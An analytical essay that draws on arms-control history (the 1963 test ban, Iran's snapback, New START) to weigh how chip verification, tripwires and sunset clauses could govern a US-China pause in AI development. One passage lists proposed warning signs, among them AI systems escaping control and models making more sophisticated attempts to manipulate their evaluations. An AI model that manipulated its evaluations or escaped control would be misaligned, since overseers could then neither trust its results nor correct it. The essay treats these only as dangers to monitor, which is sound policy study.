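In March 1963 Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave senators three requirements for an adequate test ban, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament* (1963). Verification had to deter violations, although no system could be foolproof. Any undetected violation had to be too small to change the military balance substantially. And the treaty must not leave the United States unprepared if the Soviet Union abandoned it.

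### Three inspections or seven

Rusk was defending an American proposal for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, at the sites of tremors that might have been underground explosions. The Soviet Union offered two or three.

Both governments had changed the number of yearly inspections they would accept before. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the American figure from 20, meant to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors, to between eight and ten, and then to seven. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Khrushchev had usually accepted three, but he refused any in late 1961 and returned to two or three in December 1962.

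That last offer came partly from a misunderstanding. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Soviet officials believed that Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had told their deputy foreign minister two to four inspections would be enough. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, only two of them in areas without earthquakes. The two men had talked without an interpreter. In the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Dean reported that the deputy minister, not he, had asked about two or three.

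Science did affect the number of inspections the United States asked for. Rusk said that a new estimate of the number of Soviet earthquakes of a given size was less than half the old one, which allowed the United States to come down to seven inspections. But the new estimate does not explain why seven were enough and three were not.

Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the US disarmament agency, told the same hearing that his staff had taken about 170 seismic events from an average year and ruled out those that were too deep or too far out at sea, among others. Between 30 and 40 remained seriously suspicious. If there were 35, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random, seven visits would reach at least one of the tests about 70 per cent of the time, and three visits about 38 per cent. Real inspectors would choose better than that, but might also visit the right place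 and find nothing. Seismologists could refine these percentages but not determine whether a 38 per cent risk of exposure was enough to deter Khrushchev.

Rusk thought the number of inspections mattered less than how the teams would choose which tremors to inspect, how large an area they could search, and for how long. He said a hundred badly arranged inspections would give no assurance. The Soviet negotiators would not set the number aside to discuss these arrangements.

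American officials also disagreed with each other. Defence Secretary McNamara believed the country would run greater risks without a test ban than with one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that anyone could verify a ban and also wanted to keep testing to preserve American superiority, so more inspections would not have met their main objection. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on the lessons of arms control for AI, treats both three and seven inspections as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

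According to the State Department, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections on 15 July 1963, and the treaty signed in August did not cover underground tests. Like the earlier Western plan, the proposed inspections would not have exposed preparations for testing. Rusk responded to the danger of such preparations with an announced policy of staying ready to test.

### Three tasks for an AI pause

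In *How to Catch a GPU* (a GPU is a common type of AI chip), Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification of an AI agreement into three tasks. Inspectors have to keep monitored chips within the rules, track new chips into monitored sites, and find existing chips outside the system.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could keep monitored chips within the rules if every chip were in a known building and the inspectors had continuing access to it. The inspectors could watch power use and network traffic and check samples of the declared work. If doubts remained, they could have the chips switched off and confirm that the chips stayed off.

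Tracking new chips looks feasible because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, three companies supply the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

Chips that already exist are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which has identified data centres holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them, but knowing the owner does not necessarily reveal where the chips are. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

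Governments could probably do better than Epoch, which looked only for large sites and relied on public sources, because they can demand declarations and use their intelligence services. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder and leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That would still be 5 per cent of the total, several times the share that Plan A estimates China could hide. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an untraced chip may belong to a small company. But Plan A's estimate depends on declarations and intelligence closing most of this gap.

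Koopmanschap and Barten find that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, the search for chips outside the system is the first check to fail. Inspectors can still check known chips one by one, and new chips still come from the same few factories. But a smaller violation needs a smaller site, which is harder to tell from an ordinary building. If the compute needed kept falling threefold each year, a violation that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years.

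This makes it important to track new chips from the start. If none can leave the tracking system, governments need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins, and any stock they miss cannot grow. Tracking is also the only realistic way to enforce a limit as low as the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites, because nobody could search the world's buildings for so few chips.

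Nuclear inspections had the same weakness. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the IAEA's older system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections, which persuaded governments to strengthen the system. The strongest later systems have no known major failures. Each followed a weaker system, so Baker recommends starting AI verification with an incomplete system that governments could extend quickly.

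### What the proposed measures would reveal

Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026) point out that the strength of verification depends on how much access inspectors get, whether the parties or an outside body do the inspecting, and whether inspections happen automatically or only on request. The published measures for AI differ in all these ways.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How soon | Position in late 2026 | Preparation and permitted advances |
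|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | The chips a party admits to having | At the start and at each update | Governments could require them now | Declared growth in chips |
| Chip register | Where new chips go | As factories make and ship them | Proposed | Growth in chips, but not better algorithms |
| Inspectors on site | Whether declared chips are present and, with enough access, what they are doing | Continuously, if inspectors stay | Could start once governments grant access | New construction and spare capacity |
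| Records of use | Whether chips did the work their owner declared | During or after the work | Small trials | Research and internal use, if the rules cover them |
| Protected reporting by staff | False declarations, hidden projects, banned research | Unpredictable | Precedents in other fields | Research and plans to resume training |

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Most of the other methods they surveyed needed years of research. Remote location checks, for example, would need new chips or an extra processor beside each existing one, with better protection against tampering.

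Records of use are valuable only if someone can check them. Inspectors could repeat part of the declared work and compare the results, but they would need a data centre that both governments trusted with sensitive material. Scher and Thiergart consider this a lot to ask. They are more hopeful about limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data. The chips could still serve customers efficiently, but could not be used efficiently for a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to set the limits, but would not need to see any code. The limits would help prevent forbidden training, whereas repeating the work can only reveal it afterwards.

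By the summer of 2026 some of these ideas had reached small trials. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot system for repeating declared work, which uses one rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes failures as well as successes. Frontier training takes thousands of chips, so the trials are still far from a working inspection system. Amodo builds this equipment and so has an interest in its success.

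Employees could report things that equipment cannot detect, but nobody can schedule when they will come forward. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective because they have strong precedents and can test many kinds of claim. To rely on these methods during a pause between the United States and China, each government would have to believe that employees in the other country could speak safely.

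Evidence also has to arrive early enough to act on. Daley cautions that if inspectors discover a forbidden run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, governments learn what happened but get no advance warning. Checks during training would avoid this. Slow reporting could also use up much of the time available to respond. In Gan's model, a follower that starts two years into a pause needs less than six months to catch the halted leader. If governments updated the chip register every three months, about half that time could pass before they saw the figures.

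Most of the proposed measures target forbidden activity, not permitted advances like Iran's plant at Isfahan. In an AI pause that allowed data centres to grow, the register would list every new chip, and all of them would be legal. Inspectors would therefore need to report the size of the stock, how fast it was growing, and how much of it each party used for research. Governments could then recalculate breakout time regularly, as analysts did for Iran, and agree in advance what to do if it became too short.

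The three tasks cover only hardware, so research on algorithms would remain a gap. A chip count cannot reveal a more efficient training method. Scher and colleagues would also use interviews and track where researchers work, but a change of job might reveal little about what someone has discovered. Daley notes that developers can also add capabilities without a new training run by giving an existing model more computing power to reason through each problem. Permitted models could therefore become more capable during a pause even if every training run stayed within its limits.

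Preparation to resume training would be even harder to detect. During a halt, a company could choose data, write code and assign engineers for the next training run. Like the Soviet preparations of 1961, this could be a precaution or part of a decision to break out. Staff might report the work, but they might not know its purpose.

### When inspections expose secrets

A government that intends to comply may still refuse inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring must reveal enough to reassure the other side but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. They call this the trade-off between transparency and security, and consider it the main obstacle to arms control.

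In their model, one state might arm secretly and another monitors it. If we leave out the discount on future gains, monitoring deters cheating when

*[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.*

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the total benefit of the deal to both sides compared with its collapse, *G* is what the cheater gains by arming compared with being caught, and *k* is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the largest reward for compliance that the cheater could expect to lose, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating.

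If *S* is 10, *G* is 60, *k* is 1, and an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, monitoring has to expose at least 44 per cent of unfinished attempts. If the chance of success is 15 per cent, monitoring has to expose at least 76 per cent.

Now suppose that inspections able to expose more than 60 per cent of attempts would also reveal serious military weaknesses. The inspecting state might then prefer to attack or build up its own forces. A deal is possible in the first case, because inspections can expose between 44 and 60 per cent of attempts, but not in the second. Similarly, a pause could begin with acceptable inspections and later need unacceptable ones if breakout became quicker.

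Coe and Vaynman use the theory to explain why the great powers limited large warships between the world wars but not aircraft or armies. Spies could see battleships under construction, so limiting them required no inspections. Limits on aircraft and armies would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how far its military stocks had fallen.

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office responsible for his security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

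The theory fits part of the 1963 dispute. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. The theory explains less about the Joint Chiefs, who wanted to keep testing for its own sake. Coe and Vaynman also treat the cost of inspections as negligible, while in Gan's model the cost of monitoring largely determines how long an AI pause is worth keeping.

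They suggest three conditions that ease the trade-off. An outside body that both sides trusted could inspect and report only whether a state had complied. Better satellites and sensors could make some inspections unnecessary. And open societies are easier to observe from outside. Relying on an outside body can be difficult, however. In 1963 the United States moved away from international teams towards American and British ones because it wanted more rigorous inspections. That change could only have increased Soviet fears of spying.

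Daley applies the argument to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Data centres are visible, but the same chips in them may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An inspector who checked how chips were connected and used might also learn how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks were.

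Daley expects AI to make this worse. A government that fears exposure will release less data, so its rival will be less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive access, which increases the fear of exposure. Better analysis helps detect violations, but it can also extract more secrets from the same data, including stored data that a future AI system might study. Improved monitoring could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

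The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles suggests that this outcome is avoidable. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They later devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile as it left the factory without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The sensor made agreement easier because it checked only whether a missile was banned.

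Daley wants AI monitoring to work the same way. Inspectors would receive only the information needed to judge compliance, and the inspected country could check what they had collected and kept. Researchers have measured how much information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley accepts that nobody has shown that such a system would work against a hostile government. American and Chinese experts could test equipment together before their governments negotiated. Scientists did this for two decades before the comprehensive test ban treaty, but AI would need much shorter rounds of testing.

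Baker is more optimistic because governments have accepted similar exposure before. Nearly all of them disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Baker thinks secure ways to inspect chips would make AI companies' worries about secrecy no harder to manage than the worries about those nuclear disclosures, but the equipment needed is still in small trials.

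Narrow checks would also make permitted advances harder to see. Inspectors who confirm only that a data centre has done no forbidden training cannot tell how much closer it has come to a breakout. Governments could also ask for the total number of chips and the share used for research, without seeing any code. These figures would help each side estimate the other's breakout time, but they would reveal some of what Daley expects governments to protect.

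## Tripwires: agreed warning signs and agreed responses

A government that detects a possible breach still has to decide how to respond, and the debate can use up the time gained by detecting it early. A tripwire settles the response in advance. It has four parts: the warning sign, the person or body who may declare that it has appeared, the response, and the deadline for carrying it out. For example, two governments might agree that if either bars inspectors from a declared data centre, the chief inspector will notify both within two days. If the inspectors are still barred 14 days later, the other government may resume training.

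A red line often specifies a warning sign but no response. In September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew one on a cartoon of a bomb at the UN General Assembly to show how far Iran's enrichment could go before the world had to stop it. He did not say what Israel would do if Iran crossed the line, or how soon. Analysts took the line to mean a certain amount of uranium gas enriched to nearly 20 per cent, and Iran then kept its stock below that amount, so the line may have worked. But Iran kept installing centrifuges, which shortened the time it would need to cross the line. A tripwire has the same weakness if its warning sign covers only the last step and not the permitted advances that make that step faster.

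### What follows detection

In a 1961 article, Iklé asked what should come after detection, because a violator who thinks he can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" has little to fear from inspectors. In a RAND study the year before, he had sorted the possible consequences into four groups: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without an agreement, and measures that go further.

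According to Roberts, Iklé expected little from the first two, world opinion and sanctions. He thought people forget quickly, and that sanctions would worry a cautious violator more than an adventurous one. The injured country might also drop its sanctions to protect policies it cared about more. Military restoration lets the violator gamble without risking a loss, which Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Only measures that go further leave the violator worse off, and they require what he called a double sacrifice, because the injured country has to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. A government can easily promise such measures before a breach, so its rival may doubt that it will carry them out afterwards.

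Iklé also wanted evidence that the public would accept as authoritative and impartial, which bears on who should declare a breach. Roberts, writing in 2001, thought American allegations often failed this test even with allies. One example was the Reagan administration's claim that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and South-East Asia. Roberts added that some governments probably found it easier to argue about the evidence than to act on it. If each party can declare a breach alone, the response can start quickly, but the other side will dispute the declaration. An independent body would be more convincing but slower, and the parties might block its appointments.

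### How snapback worked

The 2015 Iran deal contained the best-known tripwire in arms control. The deal's text and the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed it, laid down the following steps:

1. A party that believed another was not meeting its commitments could complain to the Joint Commission, on which all the parties sat. The commission had 15 days to settle the matter.
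2. If it failed, any party could refer the complaint to the foreign ministers, who had another 15 days. Either side of the dispute could also ask for a non-binding opinion from a three-member advisory board, at the same time or instead.
3. The commission then had up to five days to consider the board's opinion.
4. If the complaining party was still dissatisfied and considered the failure "significant non-performance", it could notify the Security Council.
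5. The Council had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to.
6. If the Council did not adopt that resolution, six earlier sanctions resolutions came back into force at midnight after the thirtieth day.

The two stages could take 35 and 30 days (Security Council Report, 2025), so the procedure would last at most 65 days unless the parties agreed to extend the first stage.

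A permanent member of the Security Council can normally veto new sanctions. Under snapback, the Council voted on whether to keep Iran's sanctions relief, and the sanctions returned unless that resolution passed. Russia and China therefore could not protect Iran with a veto, because a veto would have ended the relief. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this a reverse veto.

The negotiators were precise about the response and the deadline but left the warning sign vague. A single government that believed Iran was in significant non-performance could trigger the response without persuading the others, but it could also ignore a breach for as long as it liked.

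A complaining government had good reason to hesitate, because the only response was drastic. Iran had stated that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its own commitments, so using snapback would probably end the deal. That made it a poor answer to a small breach. Sanctions relief would continue, however, if the government told the Security Council within 30 days of its complaint that the problem was resolved.

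### Snapback in 2020 and 2025

The United States tried first, notifying the Council in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, that Iran was in breach. The remaining parties and the Council's president replied that the United States had given up the right to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). The UN secretary-general declined to proceed while the matter was uncertain, and in 2021 the Biden administration withdrew the American claim. The negotiators had not made it clear enough whether a party that abandoned the deal could still enforce it.

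Britain, France and Germany began the dispute procedure in 2020 but did not pursue its later steps. The mechanism was due to expire on 18 October 2025. After the attacks on Iran that June, they offered to extend it by six months if Iran resumed nuclear talks, gave inspectors full access and let them verify its enriched uranium. Iran refused. *The risks of the draw*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, calls the offer reasonable in principle but out of touch with Iranian politics, since it asked a government that had just been at war to give up its few remaining bargaining chips in exchange for a longer period under threat.

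The three governments notified the Council on 28 August. The Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* reports that they called Iran's violations "clear and deliberate" but planned to use the 30 days to keep negotiating an extension. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed on a procedure for resuming inspections. According to Davenport's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025), the Europeans found the procedure insufficient because it set no dates for access to the bombed sites.

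On 19 September the resolution to continue sanctions relief received four votes in favour, with nine against and two abstentions (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). It needed nine in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal to postpone the deadline until April 2026 failed a week later, and the sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

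Russia, China and Iran deny that this happened. They argue that the Europeans skipped the first stage of the procedure and had broken their own commitments, so the notification was void and the resolution expired on schedule in October. Sedehi points out that the Europeans had raised the same procedural objection against Iran when it began exceeding the limits.

Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions, but they can obstruct enforcement. The committee that oversees the sanctions works by consensus, so any member can stop it from naming new targets or dealing with violations. The Council also had a panel of experts to monitor compliance, but its proposed members were never approved. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension of the panel's mandate that 11 of the 15 Council members supported, according to the Associated Press (2026).

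### Whether it worked

Snapback did not deter Iran from exceeding the limits from 2019 onwards. It may have discouraged something worse, such as leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but there is no good way to test that. The penalty had lost much of its force in 2018, when the United States reimposed its own sanctions and Iran lost much of what it had gained from the deal.

Snapback certainly came late. It sped up the Security Council's decision, which took 30 days, but not the Europeans' decision to trigger it, which came more than six years after the first breach. They had kept the threat as leverage while Iran's breakout time fell to less than a week. By the time they carried it out, bombing had severely damaged the enrichment programme.

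The charge that snapback made matters worse is only partly fair. Iran responded by suspending its new arrangement with the IAEA, which had been the most promising way to get inspectors back. But Al-Monitor (2025) reports that Iran's parliament had already passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency after Israel began its bombing in June. The attacks therefore did most of the damage to inspections, and snapback made that damage harder to repair. ECFR also argues, correctly, that the Europeans used up their most powerful leverage, but without an extension they would have lost it three weeks later anyway, and the sanctions now have no end date.

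### Staying ready after the 1963 test ban

The United States took a different approach when it accepted the partial test ban. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support conditional on four safeguards: a vigorous programme of underground tests, well-staffed weapons laboratories, the ability to resume atmospheric tests quickly, and better monitoring of foreign tests. President Kennedy gave the Senate's leaders written assurances along these lines on 10 September 1963, and the Senate approved the treaty two weeks later by 80 to 19.

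The third safeguard worked like a tripwire, although the United States never negotiated it with Moscow. If the president judged that the Soviet Union had tested in a banned environment or withdrawn from the treaty, the United States would resume testing. The treaty already made these warning signs clear, and the instruments of the day could detect an atmospheric explosion without access to Soviet territory. The safeguard was meant to prevent another delay like the 236 days of 1961–62.

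Readiness makes a threat credible because the government has already done much of the work needed to carry it out. But a country that can resume testing within a month of a violation can resume just as quickly without one. American preparations under the third safeguard would have looked to Moscow much like the Soviet preparations of 1961 looked to Washington. Under the timing condition, any work that shortens one side's response time also shortens its breakout time and gives the other side less warning.

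Both governments could tolerate this in 1963. They had large arsenals, and a few months of extra atmospheric tests would not have changed the balance between them much. The Americans had also announced their policy, so Soviet leaders had no reason to treat the preparations as proof of a decision to break out. This would be harder to tolerate during an AI pause if a lead of a few months let its holder pull further ahead.

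The safeguards were also expensive to maintain. The government kept Johnston Atoll in the Pacific available for atmospheric tests until Congress stopped paying for it in 1993. By then the United States had stopped underground tests too, and the Clinton administration required its laboratories only to be able to resume them within two to three years. Nobody had violated the treaty in a way that called for the response, so the expense became hard to justify.

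### Warning signs for AI

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two governments stop arguing about how fast AI should advance and agree instead on when to slow down. Neither gains if AI systems escape control or help someone cause a biological catastrophe. The agreement would list early indicators of such dangers, and certain kinds of development would slow or stop before models became that dangerous. The indicators include rapid growth in the share of AI research done by AI, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, unusual increases in computing power, and methods that make it harder for people to see what a system is doing.

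Wagman's indicators mostly concern danger from the technology, whereas snapback responded to misconduct by a party. The two call for opposite responses. If one country secretly trains a forbidden model, the other may want to resume its own work. If a permitted model unexpectedly proves able to automate most AI research, both countries should slow down, and resuming development would add to the danger. An agreement that listed both events as warning signs without giving each its own response could set off a race just as the technology had become more dangerous.

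Undeclared compute is strong evidence of misconduct if there is enough of it. A company might lose track of a few dozen chips, but it could hardly overlook a data centre with 50,000. The parties would need to set the threshold high enough to exclude bookkeeping errors. But the search for hidden chips is the weakest part of verification, so a secret programme might run for months before anyone found it.

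Refused access is a much faster warning sign. Inspectors know at once that they have been turned away, and neither government can deny it for long. It is harder to establish why they were refused. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even after it had suspended its weapons programmes, and Iran restricted inspections in 2025 after an attack on its nuclear sites. A refusal therefore justifies demanding an explanation or another visit within days, but it is weak grounds for ending a pause.

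Signs that AI is automating AI research could give the earliest warning, because they would appear before the faster progress it makes possible. Evaluators could track how much of a company's research its models complete without help, or how quickly staff finish standard tasks with and without the models. But these figures depend on the company's internal records and on which tasks it chooses to count. They also tend to rise gradually. If the agreed limit were half of all research tasks, a company at 48 per cent and its government would have a strong incentive to dispute the definition of a task.

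### Perplexity as a yardstick

Measured capability is the warning sign that has attracted the most attention recently. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a company could pass one only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set the limits.

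To calculate it, testers take a passage that the model has not seen and record the probability the model gave to each word before seeing it. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.) If the passage has *n* words and the probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

*perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).*

Suppose a model gives the four words of a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 4. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

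The measure has advantages as a tripwire because it is a single number that negotiators can write into an agreement, and developers already track something very close to it during pretraining, months before they release a model. But language models already predict text better than people do, so the parties could not set the limit at human level. They would have to choose a limit beyond it, and no one has shown which level of perplexity corresponds to a dangerous ability.

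Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards for success. This training can make a model much better at writing software, for example, without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable with little change in their perplexity, much as missile accuracy improved while treaties limited the number of launchers.

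These objections are strongest against using perplexity alone. A sharp drop would still be good evidence that a company had trained a substantially stronger model, but a stable figure would be poor evidence that it had stopped making progress. Evaluators would need to combine perplexity with tests of specific dangerous abilities, which are closer to what governments fear but harder to standardise. They would also need access to a company's unreleased models, because a rival that measured only public ones could miss an advance.

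### Choosing a response

Published proposals offer several responses to a breach or a collapse, and they differ widely in how much harm a mistake would do.

| Response | Speed | Credibility | If the alarm is false | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer inspection | Days, if the agreement already grants access | High, because it costs little | Little harm | Low, unless the other side refuses |
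| Resumed development | At least a month or two to restart, probably, and longer to catch up | Depends on how dangerous the government thinks a race would be | The pause may end for no reason | High |
| Trade measures | Quick to impose, slow to take effect | Good if the government relaxed them as part of the deal | Reversible, at some cost | Moderate |
| Destruction of data centres under Plan A | Almost immediate | Doubtful except in a severe crisis | Irreversible | Potentially very high |

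A hypothetical calculation shows why it makes sense to begin with inspection. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance in any month that the other side is cheating, and that the agreed sign appears in 90 per cent of months with cheating and 2 per cent of months without. When the sign appears, the chance that the other side is cheating is only about 31 per cent. Even if nobody cheats during a three-year pause, there is a 52 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. But if a second check, equally accurate and independent of the first, is also positive, the chance of cheating rises to about 95 per cent.

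If the second check took as long as snapback's full 65 days, it would use up more than a third of the time that Gan's halted leader has to respond two years into a pause. The parties could save time by letting the injured side prepare to restart while inspectors carry out the check. They could also borrow snapback's default, so that permission to restart took effect on a fixed day unless the inspectors had cleared the suspect by then. A party would then gain nothing by stalling the inspectors.

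Resuming development is what Iklé called a restorative measure. It can deny the violator a lasting lead but does not otherwise punish the attempt. In Gan's model, the threat to resume is credible only if a government would rather race than let its rival overtake it. Keeping a team, data and chips ready would shorten the restart but raise the same problem as the American test preparations after 1963. A limited restart might be a more credible threat and less dangerous. For example, the agreement could let the injured side train one model up to an agreed size while the talks continued. That would be little use against a violator already far ahead.

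Trade measures could add a penalty for a breach without restarting the race. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. The article's title suggests that Washington would give up throttling in return for pacing. A concession of that kind could later become a penalty. If the United States relaxed its controls on chip exports as part of a deal, it could restore them after a breach, as snapback restored the sanctions on Iran. It would have much less to threaten if the controls stayed in force throughout. Restoring them would not affect the chips China had bought in the meantime, so the threat would be strongest early in a pause and weaken as stocks grew.

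Plan A goes furthest in preparing for the deal to collapse. Each country's new data centres would be within the other's reach, in Mongolia and Canada. If the other side tried to seize a site, the owner would destroy the equipment before leaving. Both countries would then fall back on smaller chip reserves, agreed beforehand and divided roughly according to the balance of power before the deal. One of the plan's authors thinks more distant sites would be riskier, because the two countries might fight over them, or an owner might keep its data centres and start racing.

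This arrangement would remove much of the reward for breaking the deal, since a country that seized its rival's data centres would find them wrecked and could lose its own. But a government might not be willing to destroy equipment worth perhaps trillions of dollars. It might do so if foreign troops were about to seize the data centres, but deals can also decay slowly, through late inspections, disputed counts and unanswered complaints. None of these alone would justify destroying the data centres, and by the time they added up to a collapse, one side might already have decided to race.

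## Sunset clauses: when and how a pause ends

A sunset clause limits how long a party stays bound if talks fail, but it also lets everyone know in advance when the restriction will end. The 2015 Iran deal set a series of end dates for its limits. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

### Who has to act

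Rules for ending a pause differ mainly in what happens if nobody does anything.

| Rule | What ends the restriction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | The date arrives, and only a new agreement can prolong the limits | New START after its one extension |
| Expiry unless renewed | The date arrives and a party withholds its consent | Iran's interim deal of 2013 |
| Continuation unless ended | A party decides to stop | The nuclear test moratoria of the 1990s |
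| End on a condition | An agreed or declared event occurs | Russia's 2026 pledge to keep New START's limits while the United States does |
| Withdrawal on notice | A party announces that it is leaving and a waiting period passes | The Non-Proliferation Treaty, with three months' notice |

Whether a pause ends or continues by default matters because doing nothing is easier than deciding. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after it expired. President Trump called this a "good idea", but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington had still not formally replied when the treaty ran out. If the limits had continued by default, Trump would have had to reject them openly to end them.

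A restriction without an end date can also weaken as doubts grow about whether it still serves a purpose. In an RSIS article, Cleobury suggests that governments periodically restate their moratoria. For nuclear testing, he suggests they also promise not to be the first to resume.

Notice periods give the other parties time to react, but a government can use one up in advance. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice in June with one day left. When it left in January 2003, it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained.

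### Reasons to set a date

An end date limits what a party can lose by agreeing to a pause. A government that halts for six months risks losing six months of work if the other side is only stalling. It can then resume without breaking its word, as the United States was free to do when its pledge not to test nuclear weapons expired at the end of 1959.

A sunset clause makes a pause easier to join. The early American and Soviet drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no end date, but Italy, West Germany and others did not want to renounce nuclear weapons permanently while a few countries kept theirs. The final text provided for a conference after 25 years to decide how long the treaty should last.

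An end date also makes the parties review the terms. When the first six months of Iran's interim deal ran out in July 2014, the parties extended and amended it. Iran agreed to turn 25 kilograms of its more highly enriched uranium oxide into reactor fuel and received another $2.8 billion of its frozen money.

Circumstances may change until a party no longer wants the old terms. American officials said this about New START. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, argued that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026" because China's arsenal was growing too, according to RFE/RL. The expiry date let the United States leave without formally withdrawing, but did not help it get the wider treaty it wanted.

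### Reasons to avoid one

According to the theory of repeated games, a known end date can undermine cooperation long before it arrives. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players may cooperate because each fears losing the other's cooperation later. In the last round, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both defect. If both expect that, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real governments do not follow this logic strictly, partly because they care about their reputations and can hope for a renewal. But the incentive to cheat or prepare for the end grows as the date approaches.

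A party can also wait out the talks. If the limits on it expire in a year, it has little reason to accept permanent ones now, especially if its permitted work is going well. The other side then has to offer more as the deadline gets closer.

Finally, a party may accumulate permitted capacity that it cannot use during the pause and release it all at once afterwards.

### The dates in the Iran deal

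The parties to the 2015 deal counted its United Nations dates from its adoption in October 2015 and most of its nuclear dates from January 2016, when it took effect.

| Date | What was due to end or loosen |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | The UN arms embargo |
| October 2023 | UN restrictions on Iran's missile programme |
| January 2024 | The ban on building more of two advanced centrifuge models, at first without their rotors (the spinning tubes) |
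| October 2025 | Security Council Resolution 2231, and with it the snapback of UN sanctions |
| January 2026 | The cap of 5,060 centrifuges and many limits on centrifuge research |
| January 2031 | The limits on the uranium stock and enrichment level, and the bans on enrichment at Fordow and on extracting plutonium |
| January 2036 | Monitoring of the production of centrifuge parts |
| January 2041 | Monitoring of uranium mines and mills |
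| No end date | Iran's pledge never to seek nuclear weapons, and its ordinary inspections |

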